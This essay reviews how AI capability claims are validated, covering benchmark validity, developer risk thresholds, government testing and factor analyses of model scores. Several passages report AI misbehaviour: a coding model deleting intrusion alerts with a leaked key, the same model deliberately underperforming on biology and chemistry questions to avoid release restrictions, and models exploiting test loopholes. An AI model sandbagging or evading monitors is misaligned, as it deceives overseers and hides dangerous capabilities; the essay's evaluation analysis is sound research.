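1. Name the object of the claim, meaning the property that the claim is about.
2. Decide whether it is a criterion, such as accuracy on a textbook's exercises, or a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, which nobody can measure directly.
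3. State the claim explicitly, including where it is supposed to hold.
4. List the evidence and ask how it reaches the claim. The test may measure the very property in question, predict it, or bear on it only through some construct.

Suppose a model does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Salaudeen and colleagues consider this reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, because the techniques overlap. They consider it much weaker evidence that the model reasons about mathematics like a human expert, because human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, which olympiad problems do little to test. The textbook claim is still somewhat uncertain, since contestants don't need linear algebra to solve olympiad problems. But anyone can check it by giving the model the textbook questions,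 while no comparable test would settle the claim about expert reasoning.

To judge the evidence, Salaudeen and colleagues use five kinds of validity. The right-hand column applies them to the 200 science questions:

| Kind of validity | Question it asks | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover everything relevant to the claim? | Compare the questions with graduate syllabuses |
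| Criterion | Do scores agree with, or predict, a standard that people already trust? | Compare models' scores with their marks on real graduate exams |
| Construct | Does the test measure the ability in the claim, and only that ability? | See whether scores follow other tests of reasoning more closely than tests of recall |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Remove the answer options or reword the questions |
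| Consequential | What happens when people rely on the scores? | Follow laboratories that chose a model because of its score |

Construct validity is usually the hardest to establish. The parts of the test should relate to one another as the theory of the ability predicts, which researchers can check with factor analysis. Scores should also correlate strongly with other measures of the same ability (convergent validity) and more weakly with measures of other abilities (discriminant validity). Suppose that, across 30 models, scores on the science exam correlate at 0.8 with scores for designing experiments and at 0.85 with scores on a test of recalling facts. The second correlation weakens the evidence from the first that the exam measures scientific reasoning. The exam might be measuring recall, and models that recall more might also happen to design better experiments.

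How much effort each of the five kinds of validity needs depends on the claim. If the claim is that the model would get about 75% on new questions of the same kind, the test directly measures what is claimed, so the evaluator can concentrate on content and external validity. For a claim about a different exam, criterion validity matters most. If scores on the 200 questions reliably predict results on PhD qualifying exams, people can use the scores to predict those results without agreeing on what ability the scores reflect. A claim about scientific reasoning itself needs support from all five kinds of validity.

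Salaudeen and colleagues apply the procedure to GPQA's science questions. Experts did much better than non-experts, which suggests that the questions test specialised knowledge. But the paper that introduced GPQA didn't test whether scores predict later results on other specialist assessments, or compare the scores with other measures of reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues considered only the evidence in that paper, so later studies could fill some of these gaps.

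### When two sound studies do not join

Kane's method assumes that the inferences form a chain. Reynolds argues that in AI they often don't, because different people produce the studies and someone else combines them later. Two inferences can each be well supported even though the second doesn't start from the first one's conclusion.

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when the test supplies the relevant documents, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a legal-research tool. Both findings can be true while the tool's memos are still unreliable after a lawyer reviews them, because neither finding measures how often the tool misses relevant cases. The tool might fail to find a controlling case, one that the court must follow, on 20% of requests. If the lawyers aren't told to search for missing cases, a fifth of the final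 memos will be seriously defective.

Something similar has happened with real products. Reynolds cites a 2025 study of legal-research tools by Varun Magesh and colleagues. Vendors had advertised the tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved their sources from trusted databases, but tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The vendors had no evidence for inferring from the tools' design that the answers would be reliable.

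To find such gaps, Reynolds describes both sides of each join in five fields: the object that someone tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. He works through an invented example in which an Ontario employment-law firm considers a research tool built on a model with a high score for legal reasoning:

| Field | Developer's benchmark | Firm's intended use |
|---|---|---|
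| Object | The model alone | The model with a legal database, fixed prompts and review by a lawyer |
| Population | Questions written under the benchmark's rules | Lawyers' requests about termination clauses or notice periods |
| Conditions | The test supplies the documents | The tool searches the firm's database |
| Outcome | The answer matches a reference answer | The final memo contains a serious defect |
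| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

Both columns describe "legal tasks", but they differ in every field. Each difference needs its own evidence before the benchmark score can support any claim about the firm's memos.

An argument can fail even when all five fields match. Suppose one study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, and another finds that reviewers catch 90% of the defects in drafts from those same systems. In every 100 drafts, a low-scoring system produces 40 defective ones, mostly with invented citations, and reviewers catch 38. A high-scoring system produces 10, mostly with missing cases, which are harder to notice, and reviewers catch 7. Reviewers therefore catch 45 of the 50 defects overall, or 90%. Applying that rate to each system predicts that 4 defective memos will remain after review from the low-scoring system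 and 1 from the high-scoring one. The actual numbers are 2 and 3, so the system with the higher benchmark score ends up with more defective memos. The second study needs to report how well review works for each type of defect.

Reynolds then imagines that the law firm tests the whole process on 200 past requests of each type. It decides in advance to accept the tool for a type of request only if the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious defects after review is below 3% and no memo cites a source that can't be found. For termination clauses, 1 of the 200 final memos is defective, which gives an upper bound of 2.35%, and the claim passes. When the firm adds irrelevant cases to the search results, 2 of the 200 are defective and the bound is 3.11%, so the claim remains unresolved. For notice periods, 18 are defective and even the lower bound is 5.9%, so the claim fails.

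The firm can now allow the tool for termination clauses, with review, without knowing whether the underlying model is good at legal reasoning. The local study replaces the argument from the benchmark rather than confirming it. Since the firm tested only one tool, with one benchmark score, its results can't show whether systems with higher scores produce better memos. Finding out would require testing several systems on the same requests.

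Reynolds concedes that Kane's approach can already accommodate all of this, and offers the five fields as a way to make sure evaluators check the links between steps in the argument. The figures for the firm are invented, so they illustrate the method but don't show that it improves decisions. Reynolds suggests testing that by comparing evaluators who use the method with evaluators who don't.

### What benchmark makers report

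*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often benchmark makers provide evidence of validity. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189. A language model then screened out papers that didn't fit the review's criteria, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts read these and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

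Only 53.4% of the 445 papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did, and only 16% ran statistical tests. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The 53.4% figure may overstate how often papers give good evidence of validity, because the reviewers counted fairly weak evidence, such as a paper's suggestion that its design better captured what users want. On the other hand, a paper that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a good test. The figures are also somewhat uncertain, because when two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, they agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released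 without peer review.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to show the limits of what a sound benchmark can support. They judge it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, apart from contamination. But its makers also presented it as a way to study reasoning, and Bean and colleagues wanted a clearer explanation of how solving these problems relates to logical reasoning in general.

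Official guidance on such claims is still at an early stage. In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. A report that follows this order would present its findings as answers to a question the evaluator chose beforehand. NIST also acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective. PYMNTS reports that NIST similarly cautioned against reading too much into early results from a small number of tasks in its own testing programme.

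The guide is voluntary, and NIST doesn't appear to have finalised it. NIST accepted comments until 31 March 2026, and in July the international network of testing bodies, NAAIMES (2026), still referred readers to the draft. NAAIMES leaves out of its own guide how to interpret results, so evaluators who follow it still have to decide what claims the scores support.

### Whether any claim could meet the standard

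Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in almost every paper they reviewed. Salaudeen and colleagues say that validation never ends, and that AI researchers have no explicit nomological network for the abilities they discuss. A sceptic could object that a standard nobody meets is useless because it counts against every capability claim equally.

Salaudeen and colleagues answer that the standard still separates narrow claims from broad ones. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item on their checklist, and ask authors to explain the ones they skip. Reynolds adds that the effort should depend on what is at stake. A small firm could check a few closed files, run the tool for a while without relying on its output and record the errors, then allow it for a limited purpose. Wider use takes more work to justify because it depends on a broader claim.

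These replies work well for claims about tasks that people can observe, but less well for the claim that a model reasons scientifically at expert level. Reynolds reports Timo Freiesleben's objection that breaking a claim into inferences doesn't explain what a word like "reasoning" means when we apply it to a model, and that only a nomological network could do so. Reynolds replies that he isn't trying to define reasoning, which is fair but leaves the word unexplained. No one says how much evidence would be enough either, so two careful evaluators could agree about every study and still disagree about whether the model reasons.

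An evaluator can also respond to a failed claim by narrowing it until the data support it. Reynolds recommends writing down the claim, and the results that would defeat it, before looking at the data. Even then, the surviving claim may be too narrow to be useful.

The standard applies to sceptical claims as well. The model's 50 wrong answers can't establish that it doesn't reason like an expert.

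### Benchmarks as guides for engineers

Some defenders of benchmarks could accept all of this but object that engineers use benchmarks to choose between methods, not to discover what a model can do. An engineer doesn't need a theory of visual understanding to choose between two training methods. This defense has some historical support. Stanford HAI notes that training methods and model designs that did better on benchmarks also tended to produce better models for other tasks.

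But this defence assumes that gains on the benchmark predict gains elsewhere. Engineers need evidence for that, which they can get by trying the methods on other tasks. Without that evidence, a popular benchmark can distort research even when nobody makes a claim about capability. Raji and colleagues point out that in the 1960s chess led AI researchers to concentrate on searching through long sequences of moves, at the expense of other problems and methods.

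Engineers who build products also need to know more than which method is better. Saxon and colleagues describe an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a bereavement discount the airline didn't offer. The airline then had to honour it. They presume the chatbot used one of OpenAI's GPT models, which had done very well on general benchmarks. Those scores were unlikely to predict this failure, but the airline could have tested for it by trying to make the chatbot break each line of its policies. Saxon and colleagues want to make such tests easier to build by having experts in each field set the rules and software generate new cases.

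The defence also fails once people use the same scores for other purposes. In January 2021 Microsoft said that its DeBERTa model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and called this a milestone towards general AI. The European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, and developers of those models have extra legal duties. A regulator who relies on a score needs evidence that it reflects the risk, even if the people who built the benchmark only wanted to compare training methods.

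## Capability findings set against a risk threshold

After training a model, a company has to decide, often within weeks, whether to release it and with what protections, so it can't wait for a validity argument that may never end. Companies usually ask whether the model has crossed a stated threshold beyond which it needs stronger safeguards, which is a narrower question than what the model can do. When in doubt, they err on the side of caution, as an electrician treats a cable as live until a test shows that it isn't. The argument for this approach is that a decision can be sound even while the claim about capability is unsettled.

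The risk threshold comes from a threat model, which describes how someone could cause serious harm with an AI model's help and what the model would have to be able to do. Irregular points out that several combinations of abilities would usually be enough, and that a model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of any one of them. A model that can only write deceptive emails can't attack a large company's network on its own, but adding even a basic ability to exploit flaws and move between machines increases the risk dramatically.

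### Ruling in and ruling out

Ruling a capability in means establishing that the model has it. One success can be enough, provided someone checks how the model succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a simulated network in which the coding model had to avoid software that watches for intruders. The model set off too many alarms, but it found a key that a log had exposed by mistake, used it to delete the alerts and finished the task. After OpenAI fixed the log, the model failed. In a second simulation, the model got a password from a similar leak instead of exploiting a flaw in the encryption. After OpenAI closed that leak, the model found the intended flaw. OpenAI notes that real attackers also use such shortcuts, so the first success showed some skill, but not the skill being tested.

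Ruling a capability out takes more work, because a model can fail for reasons other than inability. The tests must be about as hard as the threat, since a dangerous model might fail a harder test and a weak one might pass an easier test. Testers must also run enough attempts. Even 30 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of 9.5%. And they must make a serious effort to bring out the model's best performance. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that they don't hide the model's ability.

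That rule doesn't help if a model gives wrong answers on purpose. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI and found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model wrote in its reasoning about avoiding restrictions on its release. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

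### How much doubt justifies caution

Suppose the line is being able to help a person with basic training fix failed laboratory experiments, and an evaluator starts with a credence of 30% that the model in the running example is above it. She thinks that 95% of models above the line would score at least 70% on the 200 science questions, and that 40% of models below it would too. The model scored 75%. By Bayes' rule, her credence should rise to:

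(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 50%

A score under 70% would have lowered her credence to about 3%, so the exam can come close to ruling the capability out, but it can't confirm it. If poor prompting meant that only 60% of models above the line would reach 70%, a lower score would leave her credence at 22% and do little to rule the capability out.

Whether 22% is low enough depends on the cost of each kind of error. Restricting the model is the better choice when the credence is above this level:

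cost of needless safeguards / (cost of needless safeguards + cost of a missed danger)

If missing a danger would be 20 times as bad as restricting a harmless model, the cutoff is a probability of danger of 1/21, or about 5%. The evaluator should then restrict the model if that probability is 50% or 22%, but not if it is 3%.

Needless safeguards do have drawbacks. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, explains that automated monitors send suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to a less capable model. Some of the people these measures obstruct are trying to find and fix flaws before attackers use them. A false alarm in cybersecurity can therefore leave systems less safe, which raises the cutoff.

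### OpenAI's findings on cyberattacks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets two capability thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* stated without qualification that GPT-5.2-Codex had not reached High. In February 2026, OpenAI treated that model's successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High because the company "cannot rule out" that it had reached the threshold.

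OpenAI based this on three tests, and regards strong results on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all:

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking contests | Same level | Same level |
| CVE-Bench (flaws in web applications) | 87% | 90% |
| Simulated network attacks | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The older model had fallen short on consistency, the skill that OpenAI associates with CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's challenges three times each, so the three-point gap amounts to about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be luck. The gain on simulated attacks is larger, but a model passed a simulation if it succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts, and the networks had no defenders. Irregular also gave GPT-5.3-Codex separate attacks that required planning over many stages, and it solved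 none.

"Cannot rule out" is a fair description of such mixed evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful when he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), because he presented a precaution as a finding.

OpenAI's statements about whether its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, met the Critical threshold became firmer over four weeks. A model meets the threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, after a few days of testing, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the threshold. On 18 August,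 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" it. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), "We now believe Astra meets" the threshold, and by the release two days later it stated this without qualification in its *Safety overview* (2026).

The evidence published on 1 September was the kind that can show a model has a capability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two unreported flaws while working on it. In expert-led assessments, Astra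 also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

These results leave little doubt that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in some well-protected software. However, the official definition requires a model to be able to do this in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described attacks only on browser software and one operating system. The definition also requires the model to work without human intervention, and OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how much the experts guided Astra. OpenAI's judgement that Astra could do the same to many other systems may well be right, but OpenAI didn't report testing those systems.

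### Anthropic's two lines for weapons

Anthropic also uses two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

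The CB-1 finding is closer to a precaution carried over from earlier models than to a positive result. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that it couldn't rule out a comparable level of help with weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards. Summarising its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic (2026) still finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model passes the threshold for known weapons. It treats Opus 5.5 as CB-1 because the model is about as capable as earlier ones that it had "conservatively treated" that way. If the first model in this series was below the threshold, the comparison doesn't establish that later ones are above it.

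Anthropic speaks more firmly about CB-2, concluding that Opus 5.5 "does not cross the threshold". It relies mainly on red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The experts found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on the abstracts of papers. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the field didn't notice. This is better evidence than a low exam score because the experts directly observed the model failing at things a designer of new weapons would need. But this evidence still depends on how well the experts drew out the model's abilities. Anthropic restricts access to some biological research capabilities anyway, in case its conclusion is wrong.

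A third finding, on whether a model could replace Anthropic's research staff, has a numerical threshold. Anthropic gives the model engineering problems that the staff have already solved. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace the staff would reach 85%. That threshold is a judgement, but publishing it lets outsiders see how far below it the model scored and argue about where it should be set.

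Anthropic often judges smaller models by comparing them with more capable ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, so if Opus 5.5 is below CB-2, Sonnet 5.5 should be too. Anthropic reasons the same way about Claude Haiku 5.5, its smallest current model, which it tested for weapons risks only with automated tests. On one task, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1, but it had trouble using those predictions to design new sequences. The conclusion probably holds, but a model that is weaker overall can evidently be stronger at a particular dangerous skill.

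### How the UK institute words its claims

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests models from several companies and states the conditions on its findings unusually explicitly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. These results show that the model can complete this attack, but with only ten attempts, its success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

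AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, so AISI "cannot say for sure" how the model would do against a well-defended system.

AISI was just as careful in interpreting failures. Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first, so AISI didn't infer that the model was bad at attacking such equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. A finding that Mythos Preview lacked the ability would soon have been out of date, even if it had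 been correct for the version tested.

AISI also explains how to read its time horizons. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it estimates an 80% chance of success at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies to AISI's testing setup, which limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, and only to tasks similar to those in its suite. AISI says the limit causes its tests to underestimate what models can do, and warns that the tasks cover only some of the abilities needed for real attacks. To extend a conclusion to software engineering, it relies on METR's separate measurements of software tasks rather than on its own cyber results. It declines to predict from the trend when AI will reach any particular threshold.

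### Benchmarks in European law

The EU's AI Act instead classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The clearest trigger is the amount of computation used in training. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. The Act doesn't specify a benchmark or a passing score, but the European Commission can designate a model below the computation threshold using criteria that include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its number of users.

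A developer whose model exceeds the computation limit can argue that the model exceptionally doesn't pose systemic risk, but bears the burden of proof. Doubt is therefore a reason to regulate, much as it is a reason to require safeguards under OpenAI's policy. This avoids having to choose a benchmark that models will soon saturate. But the capability threshold is relative to the most advanced models, so a high score means less as other models improve, and being among the most advanced doesn't show that a model can do any particular dangerous thing.

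### Findings without probabilities

One objection to precautionary findings is that they don't show how likely the capability is. A developer could truthfully write "cannot rule out" whether it thought the capability was 10% or 90% likely. OpenAI used the same phrase in February for GPT-5.3-Codex, which had solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attacks, and in August for Astra, which it declared Critical within a month.

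Developers can reply that they don't need a precise probability to decide. With a cutoff of 5%, they would apply the same safeguards at 10% and 90%, and any exact figure based on limited evidence would suggest more precision than they had. This is a good defence of the decision, but it doesn't help a government or a hospital that faces different consequences from a wrong decision and so needs a different cutoff. Developers could help these readers by publishing a rough probability range, or at least their own cutoff.

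Precautionary findings are also easy to misread as measurements. Developers decide to treat models as High or CB-1 under uncertainty, so counting those models does not show how many can help make weapons or automate cyberattacks.

### Developers as judges of their own models

Developers also choose the tests, interpret the results and set the thresholds. They have a commercial reason to find that a model is safe to release and sometimes a reason to advertise how powerful it is. They can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for new weapons and for automating AI research. A change may be an improvement, but it makes earlier and later findings hard to compare.

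Much of the evidence also rests on impressions. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi accepts Anthropic's reasoning that a model roughly equal to one below the risk threshold is also below it, but he objects that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are "fully saturated", which leaves the company "going on vibes". When Anthropic ran ExploitGym, another test of turning flaws into attacks, it also relied on the model being tested to judge whether each attack had used the intended flaw.

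Some findings have gone against the developer's commercial interest, which makes them more credible. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release after concluding that it might be Critical. Outside testers provide a further check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that METR and the company Frontier Design tested that model before release. OpenAI published Irregular's results on GPT-5.3-Codex even though some of them counted against the High finding.

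Outside testing doesn't cover every claim, though. SecureBio, which assessed the biological risks of OpenAI models, did not systematically test how easily users could get round the safeguards, and said it was uncertain whether they would withstand a highly motivated user. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5.5 cites METR's results to support its conclusion about AI research, but names no outside organisation to support its conclusion about new weapons. Independent testing would add most to a negative finding of that kind, because a reported failure is only as convincing as the effort behind it, and the developer has little commercial reason to keep trying. Other people can often check a reported success by repeating the attack.

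## Whether models have one general capability or several

A model's score of 75% on the 200 science questions may also be evidence of how well it programs or understands contract law. If models that do well in one field nearly always do well in the others, a few benchmarks can support claims about many fields, but if the abilities vary independently, each field needs its own tests.

The more strongly scores on two tests are correlated, the more accurately a model's score on one predicts its score on the other. If models' scores on a programming test have a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.73 with their science scores, a model's science score predicts its programming score with a typical error of about 10 points. With a correlation of 0.95, the error would be about 5 points.

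### One factor, three or eight

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues made the first attempt to use factor analysis to find the abilities behind language models' scores. They analysed the results of 29 models on HELM, a broad collection of language tasks, and found three factors, which they labelled language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The factors overlapped, with comprehension correlating at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Kearns points out that the three factors fit the data less well than social science usually requires, as the researchers had expected with so few models.

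Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested openly available models, and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. The average correlation between the twelve tests was 0.73. They tried to sort the tests into categories from research on human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. The structure that did fit had a general factor that affected every test and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

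The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores. In people it typically accounts for 40% to 60% (Krakauer, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed a newer sample of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance.

Other researchers have found as many as eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The counts differ partly because researchers use different rules for deciding when a factor is small enough to dismiss as noise.

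### How much of the general factor is size

A general factor might mostly reflect differences in model size. Kearns tested this using the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Zhu reports in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) that an ordinary factor analysis gave a single factor that rose with the number of parameters and accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared. When Kearns subtracted the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

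Knowing one score reduces the typical error in predicting another by about 23% when their correlation is 0.64, but by only 12% when it is 0.48. Among models of similar size, one score is therefore likely to predict another less well than the raw correlations suggest.

Kearns argues that a good account of capability should include size as one of its causes. His structured capabilities model does this in three stages:

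1. It converts each subtask score to log((score − guess rate) / (1 − score)), which corrects for guessing and straightens the S-shaped relation between size and score. A score of 75% on four-option questions becomes log(0.50 / 0.25), or 0.69.
2. It gives each language model several capabilities. Each capability is a weight times the logarithm of the model's parameter count, plus an amount peculiar to that model.
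3. It treats each converted score as a weighted sum of the capabilities, plus an error peculiar to the subtask.

Kearns reports that this method fitted the scores better than factor analysis without size, on measures that penalise needless complexity, and that the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on held-out subtasks more accurately than the principal-component method of Ruan and his colleagues. Their method has no term for errors peculiar to one test, so a quirk of a test's answer format can be mistaken for capability. The held-out subtasks were all multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, so the result is evidence about new kinds of short puzzle but only weak evidence about other tasks, such as programming.

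If larger models really are better at almost everything, subtracting the effect of size also removes some of the general ability. The dominant factor could therefore disappear even if general ability is real.

### Zhu's two tests

Companies rarely publish the parameter counts of their best models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Zhu took the data from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing organisation, on 6 July 2026. They covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Zhu calls four of the benchmarks economic because they imitate paid professional work or multi-step jobs that require tools, such as handling a bank customer's request. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

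Zhu extracted three factors from the scores. The first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points. Zhu had decided in advance that a drop of 15 points would indicate a large date effect, but had based that threshold on a misreading of Kearns's figures. The near miss therefore matters less than the width of the 95% interval, which runs from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33.

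Zhu used parallel analysis, which compares each factor with what random data would produce, to decide how many factors to keep. A factor's size is measured in units of one benchmark's variance, so the sizes for the 12 benchmarks add up to 12. The first factor's size was 9.53 and the second's was 0.91. Zhu kept only the first, because the second was below 1.57, the size that a second factor from random data of the same shape would exceed only one time in twenty. Removing the effect of date still left one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one.

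A second factor has difficulty passing this rule when the first is so large. The first factor left only 2.47 units for everything else, and a second would have needed nearly two thirds of that to pass. The Bayesian information criterion, another common rule, selected four factors for the same scores.

If we nevertheless extract three factors from the date-adjusted scores, all four economic benchmarks load mainly on one of them, along with a hard programming test that Zhu had classed as scientific and a test of broad knowledge that penalises made-up answers. The knowledge test loads more heavily on this factor (0.69) than two of the economic benchmarks do (0.54 and 0.50). Even this factor is therefore hard to describe as economic ability.

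In the second test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. Zhu fitted each prediction method on four fifths of the models and tested it on the remaining fifth, re-estimating the factors each time so that no hidden score could influence them. With ridge regression, a linear method that keeps its weights small, the average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81%. The typical error was about 9% smaller with the factors, and squared error fell by 0.037, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.055.

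Two methods based on decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting, gave the opposite result. The three factors did worse than the plain average on all four economic benchmarks with both methods. The losses in squared error were 0.23 and 0.18, several times the linear gain. Both methods were less accurate than ridge regression with either input, probably because 96 models are too few for them, so the linear result deserves more weight. Still, the three factors' advantage depends on the choice of method, which makes it weak evidence that models have several abilities.

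The gain was not specific to economic work. With ridge regression, the three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by 0.048 on average. And when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors. So did the hard programming test, which belongs to the same Terminal-Bench family as one of the economic benchmarks. Three factors can preserve similarities between related benchmarks that an average obscures.

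The structural and predictive tests give different results because parallel analysis keeps a new factor only if it explains a good deal of variance, while predictions can improve through small patterns that no single factor captures. Zhu concludes that a leaderboard's average captures most of the differences between models, but that the separate scores are still worth reporting because they contain some further information. Zhu also concludes that buyers choosing between current models should compare those released at about the same time, because overall rankings largely follow release dates.

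### What one dimension leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes what remains in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index after removing the general dimension. The first principal component captured about half the variance, well below the 79% Zhu found. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Epoch AI used more varied benchmarks, including video and computer use, and filled gaps in the data with estimates from similar models.

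The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at office tasks and operating a computer, and low if they were good at vision and the hardest mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The pattern matches Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on agents that write code. It also helps explain why Grok 3 did so much better at competition mathematics than a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same index value.

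*AI Cartography* compares six possible structures, using more than 4,000 open models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks. Misfit measures how badly a structure reproduces the correlations between questions, so lower is better. Prediction measures how well the structure distinguishes right from wrong answers in held-out data, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Structure | Misfit | Prediction |
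|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six abilities that share a general cause | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus six unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability plus six correlated specific ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The researchers preferred the statistical model with a general ability plus unrelated specific ones, which did well on both measures and is easy to interpret. The statistical model with six unrelated abilities explained the correlations worst but predicted answers just as well, probably because the held-out answers came from the same six benchmarks. Predicting them required only an estimate of an AI model's ability on each benchmark. A general ability is useful for predicting results on a benchmark the AI model hasn't taken, which this comparison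 didn't test.

In the preferred structure, general ability rose steadily with model size. Most of the specific abilities barely changed, but the one for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, also rose. These results don't justify calling the specific abilities "knowledge" or "reasoning", because the more flexible structures still fitted well after the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random. The names of the benchmarks therefore only partly explain which questions go together.

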